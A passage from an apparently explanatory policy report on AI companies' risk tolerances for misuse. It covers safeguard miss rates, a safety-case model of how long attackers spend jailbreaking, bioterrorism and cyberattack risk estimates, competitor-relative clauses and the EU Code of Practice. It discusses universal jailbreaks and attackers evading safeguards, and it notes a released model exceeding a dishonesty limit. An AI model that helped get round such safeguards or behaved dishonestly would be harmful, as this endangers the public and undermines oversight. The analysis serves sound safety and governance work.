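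### The disagreement over xAI

The assessors disagreed about whether any company had a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues wrote that none did, and gave xAI 0 per cent on that criterion. The Future of Life Institute credited xAI with a numerical threshold, which requires a system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

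xAI's text supports the institute. The rule is a condition for "system deployment", and a very capable model can meet it by refusing to answer. It is also nearly the same measure as one that Stelling and colleagues give as an example of what they were looking for, a refusal rate above 99 per cent. A system that answers fewer than 5 per cent of restricted questions refuses or blocks more than 95 per cent of them.

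Stelling and colleagues classified the rule as a key risk indicator, with withholding deployment as the required control. Elsewhere in their assessment of xAI, they wrote that the company seemed to use its tests to measure risk both before and after safeguards. The second description fits the text better, and it is hard to reconcile with a score of zero, which they reserve for things a company does not mention at all.

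A low score would still be fair, because the criterion requires a safeguard threshold to match each danger threshold. xAI had a single limit for biology and chemistry, whatever the model's abilities, and none for cyberattacks. Even full marks on this criterion would add less than one percentage point to xAI's total. SaferAI's researchers, like the institute, complained that xAI had not tied the limit to threat scenarios.

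### How much the scores can show

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' policies but not their system cards or safeguard reports. They reasoned that a policy is a lasting commitment, while a card may describe only what a company did once, and that companies vary greatly in how much they publish. They therefore did not count OpenAI's requirement that its fast classifier catch at least 95 per cent of biology content, or Anthropic's forecast of how often public jailbreaks would work. The claim that companies had no numerical standards for safeguards is true of most policies but not of everything the companies published. The finding about risk tolerance still holds, because neither figure limits the probability of harm.

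The choice of documents affects the rankings too. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study. In Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which also covers what companies do in practice, Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

The scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could score well even if it broke its promises or set a danger threshold so high that it would notice a dangerous model too late. xAI received 50 per cent for its policy on halting work when safeguards fall short, partly because it had set limits for deployment. Yet within about a week of publishing those limits, it had released a model that exceeded the one on dishonesty. Scores could also be too low. Google DeepMind, for example, would get no credit for anything in its unpublished safety case for Deep Think.

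SaferAI also helped write the framework of one of the companies it graded, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall. SaferAI disclosed this, and G42 scored only 7 per cent on setting a tolerance, so there is little sign of favouritism in that score.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are harder to check. Its experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute kept their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the lack of a numerical tolerance lowered Anthropic's grade. The institute also graded xAI on the company's August 2025 framework, although xAI had published a newer one in December.

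A standard borrowed from aviation and nuclear power may also be too demanding for a young field. Those industries developed their safety practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. Their results partly support this defence. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75 per cent on governance, but only 23 per cent on setting a tolerance. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but they would find little to copy on tolerance. The researchers suggest that good methods for analysing these risks may not exist yet.

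This is a better excuse for missing risk estimates than for missing risk tolerances. Estimating the chance of a biological attack is hard, but a company can choose a tolerance before it knows how to measure the danger well, because the choice is about how much danger other people should have to bear. It can also ask regulators or the public what they would accept, which requires no new science. At first, nobody could test precisely whether the company was staying within its limit, but people could debate whether the limit was right.

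How much the low scores matter also depends on the framework's purpose. A flexible policy may suit a company that is still learning to manage a new kind of risk, but it works much less well for outsiders who want to hold the company to its commitments. Stelling and colleagues concluded that current frameworks fit the first purpose better.

### Tolerances that depend on competitors

Some companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines these clauses for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It starts by distinguishing absolute risk, the total amount of risk, from marginal risk, the amount that something adds to a baseline. If the chance of an attack is 2 per cent a year without a model and 2.1 per cent with it, the absolute risk is 2.1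 per cent and the model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points.

Marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, and it is often sensible to compare a model with an earlier state of the world, as marginal measures like uplift do. But if the baseline includes competitors' current models, a careless competitor can raise it, and a company can then release a more dangerous system while reporting the same marginal risk.

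Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's clause had grown broader over time. In 2023, the company said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protections passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds and this created a serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act.

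A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would reach the threshold, because an attacker could use the other one.

The assessors differ on when Google DeepMind adopted its clause on competitors. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's tolerance score because its September 2025 framework let it justify a release by comparing the added risk with competitors' models. They wrote that the February version had no such provision, but Williams and colleagues quote a February line that made the company's adoption of the framework's protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind had therefore already tied its conduct to its competitors', and in September it went further by using the comparison to judge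 whether a model's risk was acceptable.

The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If an attacker can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model may prevent few attacks while taking its developer time and money. But a company relying on this argument has to show that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the total risk. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it would struggle to do so for a competitor's model, which it can examine only from outside. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, so competitors can easily underestimate them.

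Total risk may rise even if the company judges its competitor correctly. Williams and colleagues point out that the company would avoid a rise only if attackers knew about the less protected model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose each company allows itself to add 10 per cent to whatever risk existed before its release. After ten releases, the risk would be about 2.6 times as high, although every company had kept to its own rule. No company controls the total, but each could avoid this effect by measuring added risk against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a certain year.

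The least careful company can also lower everyone else's standards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than that company would limit the decline but not prevent it. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they do so to prevent a decline, by requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

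The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. It also found that some had made pausing conditional on what competitors did.

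## Can the remaining risk be estimated?

A company needs some estimate of the residual risk to tell whether it is staying within a risk tolerance. Most of the safeguard figures that companies published in 2025 were block rates or miss rates, the shares of dangerous test requests that safeguards stop or let through.

### From miss rates to risk

OpenAI's two miss rates for ChatGPT agent show how far such figures are from an estimate of risk. Multiplying them implies that the system would leak an unsafe answer to about 2 per cent of difficult prompts (0.121 × 0.162 = 0.0196). If someone made 100 independent attempts, each with that chance of success, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86 per cent (1 − 0.9804¹⁰⁰).

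This is not a forecast. The failures are probably not independent, and if the monitor missed exactly the answers that the model wrongly gives, the leak rate would be 12.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent. If an attacker kept repeating one method that does not work, the chance of a leak would stay close to 2 per cent even after a hundred attempts. OpenAI might also ban the account long before the hundredth attempt, and a person with one leaked answer would still be very far from having a weapon.

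A developer therefore needs a way to use test results to estimate harm, and UK AISI helped to develop one. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the difficulty is finding a measure of safeguards that lets a developer set a threshold for a given level of risk. The paper proposes measuring the effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards.

### The example safety case

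*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the whole argument for an imaginary developer that wants to show its AI assistant adds less than a threshold, T, to the harm expected each year, counted in deaths or dollars. T is a risk tolerance because it limits probability and severity together.

The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. None of the four companies' reports specified the attacker's budget. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

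The developer first asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. A red team then tries to get answers from the safeguarded model. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading the safeguards. The resulting curve shows how much time an attacker needs for each further answer.

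Account bans would make these results erratic, so the developer tests them separately. During the main test, red teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty for each of these bans. A second team determines the size of the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks.

The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It starts from a simple formula for the harm expected in a year:

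R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds, which the developer compares with T.

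The red team's results enter through the chance of success. Let p(t) now stand for the chance with an unguarded model and s(t) for the chance with safeguards. If an attacker uses Q answers a day, r answers take r/Q days of work. Evading the safeguards for those r answers takes a further E(r) days, so:

s(r/Q + E(r)) = p(r/Q)

The attacker makes the same progress as before but takes longer. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by slowing attackers down, so that more of them give up or run out of time before they succeed.

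### The same safeguards with a more skilled attacker

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose five people a year make a serious attempt, each willing to spend 180 days on it, and each success would kill 10,000 people. Without AI, each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, so the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. With an unguarded model, the chance is 0.12 per cent after 30 days of work, 0.4 per cent after 90 days and 1 per cent after 180. Attackers use two answers from the model a day. The developer will accept 25 additional expected deaths a year.

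| Attacker | Time spent evading safeguards | Days left for work | Chance of success | Additional expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor at jailbreaking | 2.5 days per answer | 30 | 0.12% | 10 |
| Good at jailbreaking | Half a day per answer | 90 | 0.4% | 150 |
| Finds a universal jailbreak | 50 hours, once | About 174 | About 0.96% | About 430 |
| Has an unguarded model | None | 180 | 1% | 450 |

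The developer could release the model if all attackers were like the one in the first row, but not if they were like the one in the second, who causes six times the acceptable harm. The safeguards, the model and the attackers' knowledge of biology are the same in both rows. A mix of the two is more realistic. If one attacker in ten is good at jailbreaking and the rest are poor at it, the additional toll is 24 deaths, just within the limit. If two in ten are good at it, the toll is 38, which exceeds the limit.

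The third row uses the 50-hour average from Anthropic's public challenge, which is about six working days for an attacker who has six months. This attacker spends that time only once, whereas those in the first two rows have to spend time again for every answer.

The attackers' knowledge of biology matters too. Suppose they are trained biologists with a 2 per cent chance of success without AI and 3 per cent with an unguarded model. The model multiplies their chances by only 1.5, compared with ten for the novices, yet it adds 500 expected deaths a year, slightly more than in the novice case. A company that measures uplift as a ratio could wrongly conclude that experts are the smaller worry.

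### What the safety case takes for granted

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their formulas and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can still choose its inputs so that any error overstates the risk. For instance, they let red teamers pick the easiest requests first, although a real attacker would need particular answers in a particular order. They also want red teamers who are better at jailbreaking than the average novice attacker, earn large sums for success and hold no shares in the company.

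Two of the assumptions are hard to make safe in this way. The formulas assume a fixed number of attempts per year, so they leave out anyone who tries only because AI has made success seem possible. They also treat each attempt as independent, although one published jailbreak can help many attackers at once.

Clymer and colleagues simulate published jailbreaks separately. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the safeguards stop working completely. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed T, because novices need time to turn the new answers into progress. A developer that repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore stay within its tolerance. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the three-month estimate depends on attackers being slow. Clymer and colleagues leave open what a developer should do about harms that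 someone could cause within days.

The red team keeps working after release and can look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as an attacker would. The developer updates its risk estimate as the team finds new weaknesses. A sharp rise in the estimate is a useful warning even if the starting level was wrong.

For several of the most important claims, however, the only evidence in the safety case is "expert assessment". Experts judge whether the requests represent a real attack, whether the inputs are cautious enough, and whether the six assumptions err on the side of caution. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift part a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also warn that a developer that is cautious at every step may raise false alarms.

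In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had records of how long people spent attacking their safeguards, but neither published estimates of how many attempts to expect, how long attackers would persist, and how much damage they would do. Those estimates are needed to calculate the remaining risk from the hours recorded.

### A model of biological attacks

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to supply such estimates for one kind of attack, in which a person acting alone, or a very small group, makes a virus and starts an epidemic. The study, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), multiplies six quantities:

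- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who could also get past real-world obstacles, such as the police and checks on DNA orders
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimated the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology (about 150,000 worldwide with enough money), people with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (about 20 million), and everyone else (about 200 million). The last two groups are so large that even a small improvement in what graduates can do adds many more capable people than a large improvement among biologists.

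In the main scenario, a future AI system enables an extra ten in every hundred science graduates in a controlled trial to make an influenza virus in the laboratory. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security specialists rates highly. Righetti considered each range in brackets 90 per cent likely to contain the true value.

| Quantity | Baseline | With the AI system, before safeguards |
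|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates able to make a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science graduates able to make a virus | 1% | 11% |
| Others able to make a virus | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of an epidemic from such an attack, per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold with the AI system, but the ranges with and without it overlap. The top of the baseline range, 1.4 per cent, is slightly higher than the central estimate with the system.

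Righetti also estimated how long attackers persevere, which Clymer and colleagues call f(t). Evidence from past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters suggested that roughly half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend one month, about 32 per cent would spend three months and about 8 per cent would spend a year, though the range for a year is 2 to 30 per cent. Righetti checked the pattern against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. If the rule is right, safeguards that triple the time an attack takes would make about two-thirds of attackers give up, but those who persist longest are the most likely to succeed.

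The results also show that assuming a fixed number of attempts can badly understate the risk. When Righetti raised only the share of science graduates who could make a virus, to 10 per cent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only the share who would try was raised, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both gave more than 100,000. A model could raise both if it makes an attack easier and word of this attracts more people to try.

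Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events, reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, close to Righetti's result. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. They also disagreed sharply with one another, and some gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap.

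Righetti's figures describe the risk before any safeguards, so they are only a starting point for estimating the residual risk. A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, came closer to estimating it. The survey asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if developers also kept model weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

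By these medians, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the 0.4 per cent figure reflects measures by both AI companies and DNA suppliers, so no company could cite it as the residual risk of its own model. The experts were also asked to imagine the protections were in place, so their answers do not show how well any real set of safeguards works.

### A model of cyberattacks

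Cyberattacks are a useful comparison because they happen all the time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To calculate the chance of success, it splits the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assumes that an attacker must complete every step.

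They then linked these quantities to AI systems' scores on two tests of hacking skill. Experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete a particular step with the help of an AI system that can solve a particular task. This design means a company could update the estimate whenever a new model scored higher, without starting again.

Murray and colleagues used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates privately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values at random from these ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the total damage that reflects the experts' uncertainty.

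For one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies, each expert had to make about 50 estimates and write a reason for each. To cover the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. They compared its answers on ransomware with those of the human experts. The probability estimates differed by less than 6 per cent on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compounded, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

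The risk models showed added risk from 2025 AI systems in seven of the nine cases. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, risk appeared to fall. Murray and colleagues attributed this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its overly narrow ranges. They advised against using any of the numbers to make decisions yet.

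They also left safeguards out, assuming that determined attackers could get round them. They explained that safeguards can be included by multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gains unrestricted access to the model. Red teaming is supposed to reveal that chance, so a company with good test results could supply that figure itself.

### The objections to putting a number on it

Anthropic declined to set a numerical target partly because it lacked real-world statistics. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, say the main argument against using limits on risk to make decisions is that risk is hard to estimate. There is little data on past incidents, researchers understand AI systems poorly, and the relevant facts are split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about terrorists.

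The gap is wider for some parts of the estimate than for others, though. Righetti rated the evidence on the number of qualified people and on deaths in epidemics as high, and the evidence on who could make a virus, who would want to, and whether it would spread as low. Experiments can improve some of the weak evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a mid-2025 controlled trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. After also seeing one another's forecasts, they agreed much more closely.

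Plentiful data does not guarantee a good estimate either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while experts on biological attacks have to rely mostly on judgement. Yet Murray and colleagues found that attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide their losses, and their human and simulated experts still differed more than tenfold. Uncertainty this large comes partly from multiplying uncertain quantities together. If six independent quantities are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 15 in either direction. The top of that range is more than 200 times the bottom, which makes it about as wide as Righetti's range for deaths.

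An estimate like this may convey false precision, because a reader may remember "1 per cent a year" and forget that the range ran from 0.15 to 13. A company can publish the range and also make its decision depend on it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes triggers based on percentiles. If a developer would accept a 5 per cent annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti's central estimate would pass, but the 95th percentile, 13 per cent, would not. A developer that had to pass at the 95th percentile would have a reason to pay for better evidence, because narrowing the range could be enough to permit a release.

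Ranges help only if they reflect how much the experts do not know, which experts sometimes misjudge. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Among Murray and colleagues' nine experts, some appropriately gave wide ranges when they disagreed with the group, but others were just as confident as when they agreed. One expert estimated that attackers with AI would do only a third as well on one measure as attackers without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

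Another problem is that most of the expected harm may come from a few rare disasters that nobody has seen, and people find it hard to judge how likely or how bad these would be. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme outcomes separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain size instead of the average harm. Risk tolerances usually take that form too.

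Supporters of numerical risk estimates often cite the nuclear industry. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. This shows that a serious regulator can use such estimates, but unlike a reactor, an attacker looks for weaknesses in the safety systems. Research on terrorism is the closer precedent, and it is less encouraging. Righetti cites two scholars who used similar models to estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

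The acceptable level of risk also varies among the older industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. The limit a company adopts determines how precise its risk estimate has to be. Righetti estimated that the AI system in the main scenario would add about 1 percentage point to the annual chance of an epidemic, with a range of 0.1 to 10. To reduce that added risk to 1 in a million, safeguards would have to prevent between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent of the additional epidemics, which no exercise with a few dozen red teamers could demonstrate. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, safeguards would have to prevent between 0 and 99 per cent of them, or 90 per cent under the central estimate. A company could plausibly test whether its safeguards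 reach 90 per cent.

A company also has a motive to underestimate the risk. In the invented example above, changing the time lost per answer from half a day to two and a half days turned a forbidden release into a permitted one, and an outsider who saw only the final figure would not notice. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that regulators check the estimates, that companies bring in outside assessors, and that different assessors estimate different steps of an attack so that no one can manipulate the total. Qualitative arguments can be abused in the same way, and a reader is less likely to notice because words such as "significant" have no inputs to check.

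The most persuasive reply to the sceptics is that releasing a model means accepting some level of risk, whether or not the company writes that level down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. Refusing to estimate the increase does not make it smaller. This reply does not prove that anyone can estimate the risk well, but it does mean that the uncertainty is as much a problem for the decision to release the model as for the estimate.

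### Using estimates without obeying them

Koessler and colleagues take a middle position. They recommend that a company first decide what likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It should then model how harm could occur to work out which abilities would push the risk past that limit and which safeguards would bring it back within the limit. Those abilities become its capability thresholds. In day-to-day decisions, the company would rely mainly on these thresholds, which are easier to test.

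Righetti's work shows how this could work in practice. If a model that enables ten more graduates in every hundred to make a virus adds roughly 1 percentage point to the annual risk, and society would accept only a tenth of that increase, the company should require strong safeguards well before a model helps that many. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but unlike the term "meaningful uplift", it would still give the company a reason for its threshold that others could examine and dispute.

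Estimates would also let a company compare risks. If it estimates the risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks in the same units, it can see whether it is spending most of its effort on the smaller one. A company that sets each capability threshold by intuition may accept far more risk in one field than in another without noticing.

Koessler and colleagues would let a risk estimate inform the release decision but not settle it. An estimate above the limit might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, without automatically blocking the release. GovAI, where all three worked, likewise argued in comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST that comparing estimated risk with a threshold should not determine whether a developer releases a model. If estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would give them more weight.

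By 2025 the companies had followed only part of this modest advice. They had capability thresholds but had not published the acceptable level of risk those thresholds were supposed to be based on.

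## The European Code and the company documents of 2026

Since July 2025, AI companies have been able to sign a European code that commits them to specify when they consider a model's risk acceptable. The code, called the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm such as a biological attack or a loss of control over AI.

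### What signatories promise

The central promise is Commitment 4 of the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and "determining whether the systemic risks stemming ...". They also commit to deciding, based on that determination, whether to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model.

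For each major risk, including CBRN weapons, a company must define tiers that "are measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities". At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. The company may add risk estimates to its tiers but does not have to. The tiers are therefore much like the capability thresholds that most companies already had, and a company can comply without stating the highest probability of a catastrophe it would accept.

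The Code is stricter about the reasoning behind the tiers. A company must justify how using the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. In SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks, no company had shown this. The company must also include a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, for tests that understate its abilities, and for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but sets no minimum size.

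Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may do so in words. One of the Code's examples is "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". A company could describe the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic that way whether it put the annual chance at 1 per cent, which is Righetti's central estimate, or at 1 in 10,000.

The table compares the Code with the seven parts of a complete argument.

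| Part of the argument | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Harm | An estimate of severity, in words or numbers |
| Attacker | A list of attackers for theft of the weights; for misuse, risk scenarios in "appropriate" detail |
| Uplift | Up-to-date tests of the model's abilities, compared with human scores where possible |
| Chance of defeating the safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and an account of their limitations |
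| Residual risk | A comparison of the risk with safeguards and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities |
| Risk tolerance | Measurable tiers of ability, and a justification for relying on them |
| Decision | A detailed explanation of why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail |

The comparison of risk with and without safeguards is new. None of the four companies published one in 2025, although Anthropic's small trial with a jailbroken model came close.

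The Code requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers, including insiders, its security should stop from stealing its model, but it does not require a signatory to define the budget, jailbreaking skill or number of the people who might misuse the model through an app. Those assumptions had the largest effect in the example safety case.

### Who signed and who can check

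In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in another way.

The duties for the most advanced models began on 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5, but for a year nobody could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with technical discussions and will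 use these powers if discussions are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. In November, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

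Most of the information that critics wanted in 2025 now goes to the AI Office, not to the public. A signatory must give the office its full framework and, by the time it releases a model, a Model Report explaining why the risk is acceptable, removing only what national security laws require. It must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards if disclosed. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but it need not include the company's reasons for accepting the risk, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company gave regulators a good argument.

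It therefore matters how well the AI Office can judge what it receives. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), Martino Lena objects that the office is enforcing rules whose key terms the companies partly define for themselves. Companies decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, but Lena argues that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. The objection about defining terms applies directly to Commitment 4, because each company writes its own acceptance criteria and then judges whether it has met them. The claim about disclosure is slightly overstated, because signatories have to justify their criteria in their frameworks and the AI Office can ask for a record of their "key decisions".

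Several civil society organisations complained in an open letter, which Uuk describes, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

### The American state laws

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, specifies the size of the harm, which the Code leaves to companies. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks, including the thresholds they use for dangerous abilities, but they do not have to state the highest probability they would accept. The law's only indication of how likely a harm must be is the phrase "foreseeable and material",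 which determines the risks a framework must cover but does not limit how much risk may remain.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of these duties requires a company to state a risk tolerance. Audits could make companies more likely to follow their frameworks, but an auditor cannot check a model against a limit its developer has not set.

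### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it uses under the European Code. It applies alongside the company's Preparedness Framework.

The new framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the 2025 Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe under the new framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explained that the Preparedness Framework may use different definitions because it reflects the company's own evolving practice as well as legal requirements.

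OpenAI's new framework has three tiers for CBRN weapons. The second is essentially the "High" threshold that OpenAI applied to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which covers help to novices. A model reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat by itself. As in 2025, OpenAI describes attackers' training but not their number, budget, time or skill at jailbreaking.

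OpenAI wrote that this system "quantifies model capabilities", but the only number in the tiers is 2021, the baseline year for measuring uplift. The company also wrote that it decides in advance which test scores suggest a model may have reached a tier. If so, the tiers may be measurable in the Code's sense, but OpenAI did not publish those scores, so readers cannot check.

On residual risk, OpenAI wrote that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from CBRN weapons, but it published neither estimate. It also wrote that, where practicable, it estimates risks "using risk tiers". A tier would be a poor substitute for a probability, because it describes only what a model can help someone do.

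OpenAI still states its risk tolerance in words too. It will not release a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase it also used in 2025. Its only example of a safety margin is treating a model as dangerous when it cannot rule out that the model has reached a threshold, as it did with ChatGPT agent. That margin allows for errors in measuring the model's abilities. The Code also requires a margin for safeguards that fail, and OpenAI gave no example of one.

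The Code also requires companies to name the attackers their security should stop and to set measurable tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's public framework names no attackers and sets no tiers for manipulation, though the full version available to the AI Office may list the attackers. OpenAI called its approach to manipulation exploratory and argued that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

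The framework does improve on the 2025 system cards in one respect, because OpenAI now commits to documenting why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. A regulator can ask OpenAI to defend such a document, even if the public never reads it.

### Google DeepMind's acceptance criteria

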